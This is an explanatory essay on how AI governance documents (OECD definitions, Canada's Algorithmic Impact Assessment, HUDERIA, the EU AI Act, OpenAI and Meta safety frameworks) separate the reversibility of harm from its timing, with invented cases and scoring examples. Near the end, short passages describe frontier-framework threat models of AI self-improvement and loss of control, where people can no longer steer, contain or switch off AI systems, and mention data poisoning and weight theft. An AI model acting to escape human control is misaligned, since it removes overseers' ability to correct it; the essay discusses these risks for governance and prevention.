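# How AI incident reports and governance documents classify the reversibility of harm

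## What it means for a harm to be reversible, and how that differs from its timing

A harm is reversible when feasible measures can return the affected person, system or institution to its earlier state. Human-rights lawyers and some AI companies call a harm irremediable when no feasible measure can restore those affected to their earlier state or even to an equivalent position. Reversibility is one of the usual criteria for deciding how much attention an AI failure deserves.

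The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has proposed a common vocabulary for AI failures. Its paper *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD lists reversibility as a dimension of harm, along with severity and scale, but leaves it out of the definition, so an event that causes such harm is an incident whether or not anyone can repair the damage.

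People classify such events in three main kinds of document. Incident databases are public archives of past incidents. Editors of the AI Incident Database review submissions from the public, while the OECD's monitor draws on news articles, and both aim to give policymakers evidence and help prevent repeats. Reporting laws require companies to notify an authority of certain events, which the European Union's AI Act calls "serious incidents" and California's SB 53 calls "critical safety incidents". Safety frameworks are rules that developers write for themselves, in advance, to address severe risks that their most capable models might create. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, point out that little information passes between the three. Developers don't share the incident data they gather under their frameworks, and most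 entries reach the AI Incident Database weeks or months after the event.

### Five questions about one harm

Five questions about a harm are separate: when the people affected feel it (its onset), how long it lasts (its duration), when anyone notices it, whether anyone can restore the earlier state, and whether anyone can compensate the people affected. These are easy to confuse because "immediate and permanent" sounds like a single degree of badness, and "slow" can seem to imply "recoverable".

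Some invented cases show how harms can vary in both reversibility and timing. A hospital's AI booking system crashes, but staff restore it from a backup within the hour and no patient misses an appointment. A self-driving delivery van hits a cyclist, who dies immediately. A benefits agency's software wrongly calculates that a man owes £3,000, and the agency deducts the money over four years before a tribunal orders a refund. A clinic's chatbot discloses a patient's psychiatric history to a stranger, who posts it online, and two years later an employer finds the post and withdraws a job offer. An identity-checking system turns a voter away on election day.

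| Invented case | Onset | Duration | Noticed | Earlier state | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking system crashes | At once | Under an hour | At once | Fully restored | Nothing left to pay for |
| Van kills cyclist | At once | Permanent | At once | Beyond restoring | Possible for the family |
| False debt | At the first deduction | Four years | By the man at once, by the agency in year four | Money back, lean years not | Possible |
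| Medical record leaks | After two years | Open-ended | After two years | Beyond restoring | Partial |
| Voter turned away | At once | One day | At once | Beyond restoring | Token at best |

The crash and the death have the same onset and opposite outcomes. The debt lasts thousands of times longer than the crash and still ends in a refund. The voter's case is the one people tend to forget: the harm is over by nightfall and nobody can repair it, because the election has happened. (The leak depends on which harm the classifier means. The loss of privacy began on the day of the post; the loss of the job came later.)

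Duration is probably the easiest of these to confuse with permanence. Gomez and colleagues distinguish the two using the disability weights that the World Health Organization uses to compare illnesses. A disability weight measures how impaired a person is while a condition lasts, not how far they will permanently remain from their earlier state. A broken leg, for example, may have a high weight but cause no permanent impairment.

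A harm can also begin before anyone notices it. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) lists "manifestation latency", where harm appears only after a long delay, separately from harm that is present but invisible. Gomez and colleagues compare two cyberattacks that differed widely in how long defenders had to detect them. In the SolarWinds campaign, intruders had access for about fourteen months before anyone discovered them, and compromised software updates reached roughly 18,000 organisations. The NotPetya malware struck almost simultaneously across shared infrastructure, did more than $10 billion of damage, and left defenders no time to detect it first. A classifier could not tell from either delay how much of the damage anyone could later repair.

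### Whose state, restored by whom, at what cost and by when

Whether a harm is reversible depends on whose earlier state is to be restored. In the false-debt case, the agency could correct its database in a second and its accounts in a day, but the man would still have been out of pocket for four years. The same gap appears in the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which requires banks and other financial firms to set a recovery time objective (how soon a system must be running again) and a recovery point objective (how much recent data the firm can afford to lose). As Gomez and colleagues observe, these measure the recovery of systems and data, not whether anyone can reverse the consequences for people affected downstream. Medicine is the exception because the patient is both the system to be repaired and the person harmed. The four-layer assessment that Gomez and colleagues propose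 for AI incidents starts from this difference between restoring a system and reversing the harm to people.

Similarly, undoing an action does not necessarily undo its harm. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a study of software agents that change files and send messages, gives the example of a public message. Its author can delete it, but the people who read it still know what was in it. Undoing an action can also cause new harm. For example, restoring a private file from a saved copy can wipe out a colleague's later edits.

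Waghmare and Sufi also make authority part of the test. For exact restoration, whoever took the action must already be able to restore the old state without help. The same deletion can therefore be reversible for an administrator who holds the backups but irreversible for an intern who doesn't.

For Gomez and colleagues, whether a harm is reversible ultimately depends on resources, including who pays, how long recovery takes, and whether the responsible party has the capacity to do it. In their example of a model trained on poisoned data, the developer can block the bad source quickly, but the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay compromised until someone retrains it. Retraining may cost so much that the harm is reversible only in theory. Partial repair is sometimes the sensible choice. People who clean up polluted land distinguish a "greenfield" standard, which fully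 restores the earlier condition, from a "brownfield" standard, which leaves some contamination at a level acceptable for the planned use. The harm that remains after all feasible repair is called residual harm.

Under the rules set out by the International Law Commission (2001), the United Nations body that codifies international law, a state that has done wrong must restore the earlier situation unless this is materially impossible or the burden would be out of all proportion to the benefit. Legal or practical difficulty alone does not count as impossibility. The distinction between the two exceptions matters for AI because a developer who calls a harm "irreversible" may mean either that it is impossible to undo or that undoing it would be too burdensome.

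Whether a harm is reversible also depends on the period considered. The *Glossary* in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2021 report defines a change to a system as irreversible "on a given time scale" if natural recovery would take substantially longer than the period of interest. If a polluted lake needs forty years to recover, the damage is irreversible for a fishing village planning the next decade but reversible over geological time. Most people who classify AI incidents have human repair in mind rather than natural recovery, so they cannot adopt this definition unchanged, but they still need to name a period. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760* (2024), on large companies' duties towards human rights and the environment, ties severity partly to the limits on restoring those affected "within a reasonable period of time", but does not specify a length.

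### Restoration and compensation

Compensation is payment, or some other benefit, for a harm that stays in place. The law of state responsibility distinguishes it from restitution, which restores the earlier situation, and gives restitution priority. The International Law Commission took this order from the Chorzów factory case of 1928, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state must restore a seized business or, if it cannot, pay its value.

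A victim often needs both restitution and compensation. If a state returns property that it wrongly seized, the owner has still lost the use of it in the meantime. For the man with the false debt, the refund is restitution and interest or damages would be compensation, but no payment can give him back the four years.

The UN General Assembly's *Basic Principles and Guidelines on the Right to a Remedy and Reparation* (2005), written for victims of gross human-rights violations, distinguishes five forms of reparation. Restitution restores such things as liberty, citizenship, a job or a home. Compensation covers damage that can be valued in money, including physical and mental harm and lost opportunities. Rehabilitation provides medical and psychological care along with legal and social services. The other two forms are satisfaction, such as a public apology, and guarantees that the violation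 will not recur. Many people who receive money under this scheme cannot be restored to their earlier situation, so a recorded settlement is not evidence that a harm was reversible.

Khan and Prithula do not clearly separate reversing a harm from compensating for it. They rank financial and occupational harm as the most reversible of their eleven categories because restitution, re-employment, insurance or welfare can make up for it. That is reasonable for a pure loss of money, since a pound repaid is as good as the pound taken, but not once the loss has had other effects, such as the man with the false debt losing his flat in the second year. Elsewhere they write that irreversibility removes the possibility of repair or compensation, but courts award damages to bereaved families because repair is impossible.

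Restoration also depends on the baseline, which can be either the situation before the harm or the situation that would exist now had the harm never happened. Suppose an admissions algorithm wrongly rejects a student, and the university admits her two years later. She is back where she was before the rejection, but without it she would now be two years into her degree. The International Law Commission chose the earlier situation as its baseline for restitution because assessors can establish it as fact, without guessing what would have happened otherwise. EU lawmakers used both baselines in the same directive. They measured severity against the situation before the impact and remediation against the situation that would exist without it, and they let financial compensation count towards remediation. A company can therefore remediate an impact that is classed as irremediable when its severity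 is assessed.

### Four ways to relate timing to recoverability

The clearest way to classify timing and reversibility is to record them in separate fields. The European Union's *Selection Criteria Referred to in Article 4(3)*, an annex to its law on environmental impact assessment, requires officials deciding whether a project needs a full assessment to consider the "expected onset, duration, frequency and reversibility" of the project's impact. The 2011 text listed the last three, and the European Union added onset in 2014. An official using this list could enter the leaked record as late, lasting and irreversible, and the lost vote as immediate, brief and irreversible, without letting the timing affect the judgment of reversibility.

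A combined scale covers both timing and reversibility at each level. In a 2024 copy of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which federal departments use to grade automated decisions, the lowest-impact decisions are "reversible and brief" and the highest "irreversible and perpetual". The crash and the death fit the two ends well. But anyone grading the false debt, which is reversible but not brief, or the lost vote, which is brief but not reversible, has to ignore half of the description. The government has since reworded the passage, and by July 2026 the levels "also vary based on the duration and reversibility of the decision", so a single grade still combines both.

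Suppose a rule required companies to report any harm that is "immediate or irreparable". The crash would qualify because it is immediate, the leaked record because it is irreparable, and the death because it is both. The false debt is neither, so it would not have to be reported. The rule is a defensible way to select harms for attention, because people have no time to react to sudden harm and no chance to correct irreparable harm later. But the resulting list is a poor record, because someone who reads it later cannot tell which criterion each harm met.

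Finally, a document may use timing as a proxy for recoverability. Khan and Prithula treat reversibility and duration as distinct attributes, yet they describe short-term harm as "temporary with high recovery potential" and medium-term harm, lasting one to ten years, as possibly reversible. The lost vote would then count as highly recoverable because it was short. The IPCC once built timing into the definition itself. According to The World's *The climate word of the day is 'irreversible'* (2014), it called a change irreversible if natural recovery would take significantly longer than the change itself had taken. Under that definition, damage that needs fifty years to heal was irreversible if it built up in one year, but not if it built up over sixty. The 2021 definition drops that comparison and uses a period of interest instead.

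### When delay makes a harm permanent

Timing still affects whether a harm can be reversed, because delay can make it permanent. If a company keeps its backups for thirty days, staff can restore mistakenly deleted data if they notice the mistake on the fifth day, but not if they notice it on the fortieth.

The International Law Commission cites a 1933 case about forests in the Central Rhodope mountains that a state had wrongly taken. The arbitrator refused restitution, partly because by the time of the claim the forests were no longer in the same condition and other people had acquired rights in them. The claimant had also owned only a share in the forestry operations, and the other participants had brought no claim. A prompt return would not have removed that obstacle, but it would have avoided the worst of these obstacles.

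Late reporting can also make harm from AI incidents irreversible. Gomez and colleagues warn about rules under which a company escalates only confirmed harm. A developer may know that someone has stolen a model's weights but be unable to see what the thieves do next. By the time anyone confirms an injury, the harm may have spread too far to reverse. They propose that companies escalate a few such events immediately, before any harm appears.

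Late discovery is a reason to check whether the harm can still be repaired, and fast onset is a reason to respond quickly, but neither determines whether the harm is reversible. The tribunal could order the same refund in the fourth year as in the first, although the man had been without the money for longer, and even an immediate response would not have helped the cyclist.

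## Grading possible harm before a system is used

An organisation that assesses an AI system before using it has to estimate how bad any harm would be. Much of the vocabulary for that estimate comes from the *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011.

### Severity and delay in the UN Guiding Principles

Under the commentary to Principle 14, companies judge the severity of a human-rights impact by its "scale, scope and irremediable character". A 2012 interpretive guide from the UN human rights office defines scale as how grave the impact is, scope as how many people it affects, and irremediable character as any limits on restoring them to their previous situation. An impact can be severe on one of these criteria alone, so harm to a single person may qualify because it cannot be repaired. The criteria do not include onset or duration,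 although a company might reasonably treat a longer harm as graver.

Under Principle 24, companies that cannot address every impact at once should start with those "that are most severe or where delayed response would make them irremediable". The second criterion covers harms that someone can still repair, but not for much longer. Suppose one company discovered on the same morning that it was responsible for both the leaked psychiatric record and the false debt from the earlier examples. The debt might be more serious, but the company could refund it as completely next week as today. The post containing the medical record may have had three readers so far, and may have thousands by next week. Principle 24 would justify dealing with the post first.

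This approach treats time more carefully than most later schemes do. How long repair will remain possible is what matters, and an assessor cannot infer that from how quickly the harm arrives or how long it lasts.

The Guiding Principles contain no points or levels for grading severity. According to the commentary on Principle 24, severity is relative to the other impacts the company has identified. A company can therefore rank its own problems, but a regulator needs grades to compare two companies or to decide which systems need a human to sign off each decision.

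### HUDERIA

The Council of Europe, a 46-country human-rights organisation, adapted the UN criteria for AI. In November 2024, its Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted HUDERIA, a non-binding method for assessing the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Assessors first study the context in which a system will operate and consult the people it may affect, then estimate the severity and probability of each possible impact. They judge severity by scale, scope and reversibility. Reversibility replaces the UN's "irremediable character", so assessors consider how far anyone could repair a harm rather than whether it is beyond repair.

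An earlier proposal for HUDERIA shows why it helps to make reversibility a separate variable. David Leslie and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, drafted the proposal, which the institute published in 2022. It graded the gravity of a harm in four steps. The top step, "catastrophic", included loss of life and irreversible injury to a person's physical, psychological or moral integrity. The second step covered significant and enduring damage to things like dignity and autonomy, the third covered temporary damage, and the lowest covered harms that were none of these. The proposal therefore used irreversibility to mark the top step and mostly used duration to separate the lower ones.

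The cyclist's death clearly belongs on the top step. The lost vote is harder to place, because its one-day duration suggests the "temporary" step. If assessors judge reversibility separately, they can record that the harm was limited in scale but could not be undone.

### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government has gone furthest in turning such judgements into numbers. Its departments must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before using an automated decision system, and they must publish the result. The questionnaire places the system in one of four impact levels, and the level determines the safeguards.

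In the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the description of each level ends with a pair of adjectives, one for reversibility and one for duration. Officials amended the directive on 24 June 2025 after a fourth review, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. A consultation draft for that review, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the pairs but changed some of the words.

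| Level | 2023 directive | November 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| I: little to no impact | "reversible and brief" | "easily reversible, and brief" |
| II: moderate | "likely reversible and short-term" | "likely reversible and short-term" |
| III: high | "can be difficult to reverse and are ongoing" | "difficult to reverse and potentially ongoing" |
| IV: very high | "irreversible and perpetual" | "irreversible and perpetual" |

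In 2023, the Level III description said that impacts "can be" difficult to reverse, but it did not qualify its statement about their duration. The 2024 draft removes the qualifier on reversibility and qualifies duration instead. A harm that is hard to undo but short-lived therefore fits the 2024 wording slightly better.

The draft also moves the adjectives into the main definition, which ties the two properties more closely together. In the 2023 text, decisions at each level "will often lead to" impacts of the stated kind, which leaves room for exceptions. In the draft, a Level I decision is one that will likely have "little to no, easily reversible, and brief impacts" on people's rights, health, economic interests and so on.

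The draft was not the adopted text, but the Government of Canada still lists both properties, along with the system's context and the risk in its data, when it explains how the levels vary. In practice, the level depends on a score, not on the descriptions.

### How the questionnaire produces a score

In version 0.10.0 of the questionnaire, which departments used before the 2025 revision, respondents answered two separate questions: whether the impacts of the decision are reversible, and how long they will last. Each answer carried points.

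Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* cover a model the department trained to sort a backlog of employment-insurance claims that might need recalculating. If the model predicts no change in a person's benefit, the department can close the recalculation without an officer working through it. Officials rated the impacts "Reversible" and said they would most likely be brief, and each answer added one point to the score. The system scored 30 in total, which placed it at Level I.

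In the text box for explaining both answers, the department wrote about reducing the backlog and freeing officers for other work, which has no bearing on either answer. Several questions later, officials more usefully identify the worst case as a claimant who is due a higher benefit but whose file the model marks "no change". The department can pay that person the arrears whenever it finds the mistake, so "reversible" is fair as far as the money goes. "Brief" is more doubtful. The department planned random manual checks, and officers recalculate if a claimant inquires, but someone who never asks and whose file nobody samples could stay underpaid indefinitely.

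Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) covers two tools that sort work permit applications and approve the eligibility of routine ones. Officials again chose "Reversible", which scored one point, but said that some impacts might last months and some longer, which scored two. The assessment's total score was 52, which put the tools at Level II.

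IRCC's explanation does at least address reversibility. A refused applicant has 90 days to re-apply and can ask the Federal Court to review the decision, and the department approves many people it has previously refused. Officials added that most refusals do not have a perpetual impact and that only officers, not the tools, can refuse an applicant. These are good reasons to think that an approval can replace a refusal, but weaker reasons to think that the applicant gets everything back. A graduate who re-applies successfully may have lost a job offer in the meantime, and IRCC's answer of "Reversible" covers only the permit.

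The current questionnaire is longer, with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The total for risk, as a percentage of 169, determines the level: up to 25% is Level I, 26% to 50% is Level II, 51% to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV. Twenty of the risk questions concern impact and are together worth up to 52 points, slightly fewer than the 55 available for questions about data.

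Under the scoring rules, officials who don't know the answer to a question are to choose the option with the lowest score. In version 0.10.0, the lowest reversibility score either department received was for the answer "Reversible". If the current version keeps that order, a department that doesn't know whether it could undo a harm gets the same score as one that knows it can. A risk assessment should give the first department a higher score, particularly when officials first complete the assessment at the start of the design phase, when they know least.

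Under the other rule, a department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points deducts 15% from its risk score. It can earn points for measures such as consulting colleagues, testing data for bias, keeping an audit trail and protecting privacy. Some of these make mistakes less likely or easier to find. A recourse process, for which Employment and Social Development Canada received two points, may help to reverse them. But the deduction is the same whichever measures earned it, and a department can qualify without being able to repair the particular harm its system might cause.

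### A brief harm that nobody can undo

The voter would be the natural test of this arithmetic, but the 2023 directive excludes the Office of the Chief Electoral Officer. Suppose instead that a federal department uses software to decide urgent applications for visitor visas. A woman applies so that she can attend her father's funeral on Friday. The software wrongly refuses her on Wednesday, and the following Monday an officer notices the mistake and grants the visa. The refusal stood for five days. She has missed the funeral, and a visa cannot change that. (She may grieve for years, but she would have grieved anyway. What the refusal took from her was the day.)

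This harm, like the lost vote, fits none of the four descriptions. It is brief, like the harms at Level I, but irreversible, like those at Level IV, so an official could defend either the lowest grade or the highest.

To show how it affects the score, this example assumes that each of the two questions has four possible answers, worth one to four points, and that the department's answers to all the other risk questions add up to 50. The one-to-four range is an assumption because the two published assessments show only answers worth one and two points, and officials have since revised the questionnaire.

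| Reversibility and duration | Points for the two answers | Total | Share of 169 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, brief | 1 + 1 | 52 | 30.8% | II |
| Irreversible, brief | 4 + 1 | 55 | 32.5% | II |
| Reversible, perpetual | 1 + 4 | 55 | 32.5% | II |
| Irreversible, perpetual | 4 + 4 | 58 | 34.3% | II |

All four combinations end up at Level II. The missed funeral also gets the same score as a reversible harm that would last forever if no one reversed it. Adding the points for duration and reversibility lets a short duration offset irreversibility.

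The result does not depend much on the assumed points. To raise this system from a score of 52 to Level III, the answer "irreversible" would have to add about 34 points by itself. All twenty impact questions together are worth 52 points. For comparison, both departments received four points because their systems exchanged data with other IT systems.

Irreversibility can still move a system near a boundary up a level. If the other answers came to 40 points, a reversible and brief harm would bring the total to 42, or 24.9%, which is Level I. An irreversible and brief harm would bring it to 45, or 26.6%, which is Level II. A department with good mitigation scores would then deduct 15%, or 6.75 points, which is more than twice the three points that irreversibility added. That would leave 38.25 points, or 22.6%, and return the system to Level I.

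Under the 2023 directive, a system at Level I or II may make decisions with no person directly involved. At Levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision. A Level III system also needs approval from the department's deputy head, and a Level IV system needs it from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. At Level II, the woman would be entitled to a meaningful explanation of her refusal, and at every level to information about how to challenge it. Those safeguards work well for the false debt, because a successful challenge brings the money back, but they come too late for the funeral, where an officer needed to look at the application on Wednesday. The 2024 draft partly addressed this by requiring that recourse be "timely, effective, and easy to access", although even a quick appeal may take longer than two days.

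The designers never meant the impact level to measure reversibility alone, and a department has to publish its answers along with the total, so anyone who opens the full assessment can see that the department called the impact irreversible. But someone who reads only "Level II" could conclude that the harm is probably reversible and short-term, which is wrong about reversibility for this system. The designers may also change the weights again. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group that reviewed the questionnaire, reported that the team in charge of it calls it a work in progress.

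### What the EU AI Act treats as hard to reverse

EU lawmakers avoided this arithmetic by deciding in advance that some harms do not count as easily reversible. The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and an annex lists uses that count as high-risk, such as sorting job applications. Article 7 allows the European Commission to add to that list after weighing eleven criteria. One of them, in Article 7(2)(i), is how far an outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible", taking into account the technical solutions available to correct or reverse it. The same clause limits the Commission's discretion by stating that outcomes with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights "shall not be considered to be easily corrigible or reversible".

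The last part is a legal presumption that nobody can rebut with evidence. Under it, a bruise that heals in a week and a death both count as not easily reversible. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act applied the presumption only to health and safety. Lawmakers later extended it to fundamental rights, which matters most for automated decisions by public bodies. An agency can no longer argue that a wrongful refusal is easily reversible because an official can change one field in a database.

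The clause applies regardless of how long a harm lasts. The lost vote would receive a lenient Canadian score because it was over in a day, but it falls within the presumption because voting is a fundamental right. The missed funeral probably does too, since the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects family life, though a lawyer might dispute whether a refused visa interferes with it.

"Not easily reversible" is a much easier standard to meet than "irreversible", so copying one into a field meant for the other would be a mistake. The false debt arguably affected the man's rights to property and social security. If so, the Commission must treat the harm as not easily reversible, even though a tribunal eventually reversed the debt itself. The presumption does not apply to the Act's separate definition of a serious incident, which governs reports after something has gone wrong.

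The presumption also makes the reversibility criterion less useful. Under Article 7(1), the Commission can add a use to the list only if it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as the uses already there. But the Act treats any outcome that harms one of those three as not easily reversible, so the criterion cannot help the Commission tell worse candidates from milder ones on the harms that qualify them for the list. It could matter only for other kinds of harm. According to the Act's recitals, AI can cause economic and societal harm as well as physical and psychological harm, and the Commission would still need to judge how easily a purely financial loss could be reversed if it affected no fundamental right.

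The clause stops officials and companies from being too optimistic about repair, but it is of little use for grading harms against one another, because nearly all serious harms get the same grade.

### Whether duration can stand in for irreversibility

The Canadian pairing of reversibility with duration would be less of a problem if the two nearly always went together, and there is a reasonable case that they do. Repairable harms tend to end when someone repairs them, so the harms that last are disproportionately those that nobody could fix. Delay can also make a harm permanent, as with the expired backups. Duration is also easier to forecast than reversibility. A department knows from its own files how long appeals take, but it may have no record of what happened to applicants' jobs and families in the meantime. On this view, an official who puts "perpetual" next to "irreversible" is describing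 what usually happens.

A stricter version of the defence is that no irreversible harm is brief. The woman will never have attended the funeral, so her harm is perpetual and only the refusal was brief. This is coherent, but it means duration is no longer measured separately from reversibility. If a harm lasts until the person is restored to her earlier position, every irreversible harm is perpetual by definition, and an official must work out whether anyone can repair it before saying how long it will last. The proxy was supposed to make that step unnecessary. Departments also haven't answered the question this way. IRCC discussed how long a refusal affects an applicant, which is reasonable because most people would understand the duration of an impact that way.

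A long-lasting harm may still be reversible, because how long a harm lasts depends partly on whether anyone looks for it. The claimant whom the insurance model overlooks may be underpaid for ten years, even though an officer could have recalculated the claim and paid the arrears at any point. In that case, the long duration is evidence of poor checking. If the department graded the harm as irreversible because it lasted so long, it might conclude that repair was hopeless when it needed to search better for mistakes.

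When officials treat a long but reversible harm as irreversible, they add safeguards they may not need, which costs money and slows decisions. But if they treat a brief, irreversible harm as reversible, they omit checks that were needed before the decision and rely on an appeal that cannot undo the harm. An assessment before use is the last opportunity to prevent irreversible harm of this kind, so a proxy that overlooks it is unreliable where the assessment matters most.

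If a harm is expected to last for years, that is a good reason to examine closely whether it can still be repaired at the end. The expected duration may even be a sufficient guide where natural recovery is the only remedy, as with some pollution. But assessors cannot assume that a harm will be repairable just because they expect it to last only days.

The proxy also doesn't save much work, because Canadian officials already answer both questions, and IRCC apparently had no difficulty giving different answers. The designers could keep the two answers separate and add a rule that an "irreversible" answer triggers human review whatever the total score. The rule would apply to the visa system whether it scored 45 points or 145, though it would also require some unnecessary reviews where the irreversible effect is trivial.

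Departments publish their assessments on the government's open-data portal, so anyone could count how often the two answers differ. Two assessments, one with matching answers and one without, are too few to show this. Even a full count would cover only officials' forecasts, and checking those would require following up with the people the systems affected.

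## Choosing which severe risks to prepare for: developers' safety frameworks

AI developers decide in their safety frameworks which kinds of catastrophe to prepare for. They make this choice before they know what their next model will be able to do, whereas a department that fills in Canada's questionnaire already has a particular system in mind. At OpenAI and Meta, the choice depends partly on whether a harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable".

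Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, lists three dangerous abilities as "Tracked Categories": helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research, including the system's own improvement. OpenAI tests its most capable models for each. If a model reaches the "High" threshold, where it could significantly increase an existing danger, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. At the "Critical" threshold, where the danger would be of an unprecedented kind, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. Abilities outside the Tracked Categories have no such thresholds, so the criteria for tracking determine which abilities can trigger these requirements.

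### The wording at OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI tracks an ability if the risk it creates meets five criteria. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (nobody could cause the same outcome with existing tools and no frontier AI), and instantaneous or irremediable. An outcome meets the last criterion if its severe harms are either "immediately felt" or "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate".

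OpenAI credits Meta's Frontier AI Framework as an influence on its criteria. Meta (2025) published the framework in February with four criteria: plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Meta defines the last almost exactly as OpenAI does, but refers to "catastrophic impacts" where OpenAI refers to "severe harms".

The companies differ more over how bad a harm must be. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars, whether or not anyone could repair it. Meta gives no figures but requires "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible" effects, so reversibility enters its criteria twice. An enormous loss that happened overnight, and that everyone agreed was fully repairable, could pass OpenAI's criteria. At Meta, it would fail to count as catastrophic, however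 fast it was. ("Potentially" is a weak word, though, and very few harms of this size are certain to be repairable.)

### Which harms pass

Each of these invented cases is large enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

| Invented case | Felt at once? | Feasible remedy? | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve gas kills 5,000 people in an afternoon | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hackers wipe $300 billion from bank accounts overnight, and the banks restore the balances within a week | Yes | Yes | Yes |
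| An incurable infection spreads for a year before anyone falls ill, then kills thousands | No | No | Yes |
| Payroll software underpays workers by $300 billion over six years, and employers repay them | No | Yes | No |

The test excludes only harm that is both slow and remediable, so passing it does not show whether a harm is fast, irremediable, or both. OpenAI tracks the ability behind the harm only if the risk also meets the other four criteria.

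### Irremediable or inevitable

OpenAI and Meta both use the word "irremediable", which also appears in the UN Guiding Principles, where it concerns restoring the people affected to their earlier situation. But the two companies define it using the word "inevitable", which suggests that nobody can prevent the harm.

Suppose attackers contaminate a region's wells with a toxin that causes fatal liver failure ten years later, but a cheap drug taken in the first year prevents it. Any deaths would be irremediable in the UN sense because nobody can restore the dead, so the harm would pass the test. But the deaths would not be inevitable, because doctors would have a year to give the drug. If "irremediable" means inevitable, the harm would fail the test because it is slow and remediable.

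The companies probably meant something closer to inevitability. Under the UN reading, any outcome that met OpenAI's severity threshold because of deaths would automatically meet the criterion, which could then exclude only economic damage and injuries that heal. A test of whether anyone can still intervene would exclude more outcomes.

Meta treats "loss of control" similarly. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the 2026 successor to its first framework, defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer steer, change, contain or switch off AI systems that could have a significant effect on the world, and "cannot feasibly regain" that ability. Meta assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow but does not try to predict when. Because the harm may not be immediate, it would have to qualify as inevitable. The irreversible loss in this case is human control of the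 system, and Meta's definition does not depend on whether anyone could compensate or restore the eventual victims.

Anyone copying "irremediable" from a developer's framework into a database field that uses the UN meaning should therefore first check what the developer thought was beyond remedy.

### How the companies have applied the test

In version 2, OpenAI gave self-improvement its own Tracked Category, having previously treated it as part of a broader category, Model Autonomy. OpenAI described the risk as "plausible, net new, and potentially irremediable". A model at the Critical threshold could, for example, produce a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, perhaps in four weeks, and keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI is concerned that new dangers could then emerge faster than its staff could identify and contain them, and that people might lose control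 of the system itself.

In this scenario, capabilities grow quickly, but a model could improve for months before it hurt anyone. OpenAI was therefore right to call the risk irremediable rather than instantaneous. However, the word "potentially" loosens the criterion, because the definition requires harms that are inevitable. Some loosening is reasonable for a danger that nobody has observed, but almost any severe risk could be called potentially irremediable.

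In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear and radiological risks. A nuclear explosion is about as immediate and irremediable as harm can be, so this criterion cannot have been the reason. OpenAI explained that it cannot fully study the risk because much of the necessary expertise is classified, and that anyone building a weapon would face physical obstacles such as obtaining fissile material. It moved these risks to its "Research Categories", which cover abilities that do not meet all five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. An ability's absence from the Tracked Categories therefore doesn't show that its harm would be slow or repairable.

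OpenAI's removal of persuasion, which it had tracked under version 1, is harder to explain. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the old Critical threshold, which described content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. In version 2, OpenAI says the framework covers risks "meeting a specific definition of severe harms" and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but it does not name the criterion they failed.

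Persuasion most likely failed the severity criterion. OpenAI's explanation refers to the definition of severe harm, and it would be difficult to show that an influence campaign had killed thousands of people. OpenAI also left persuasion out of the Research Categories, which include only abilities that could cause or contribute to severe harm. If persuasion had failed only because it was hard to measure, or because its harms were slow and remediable, OpenAI could still have put it there, as it did with nuclear risks.

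Persuasion might meet the "instantaneous or irremediable" test, even though opinions usually change slowly and can change back. If a manipulation campaign decided an election, it could do to millions of people what the faulty identity check did to one voter. A court might order a new election within weeks, but if the wrong winner had already governed for two years, the court could not undo that. At the old Critical level, the judges and officials responsible for correcting the harm would be open to the same persuasion as everyone else.

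OpenAI also argues that many of the problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would handle them through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. thezvi accepts that a societal response may be necessary but denies that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. The headline of Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) presented the change as OpenAI no longer considering mass manipulation a critical risk. That slightly overstates OpenAI's position, since a risk can be serious and still fall outside the criteria.

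The either-or test is harder to apply to one item on Meta's list, AI-enabled fraud on a huge scale in which criminals groom victims over a long period before taking their money. This fraud is slow, and victims can sometimes recover stolen money. But Meta also describes AI systems that launder the proceeds through long chains of accounts faster than manual methods allow. If banks and police cannot trace the money, they have no feasible way to return it. The fraud would then count as irremediable, although the same theft might be fully reversible if a bank froze the transfers on the first day.

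### Does the test confuse speed with irreversibility?

Critics could reasonably say that OpenAI and Meta conflate the timing of a harm with whether it can be repaired. Both companies put the two properties into one criterion and treat a loss that banks can reverse in a week like an infection that nobody can cure.

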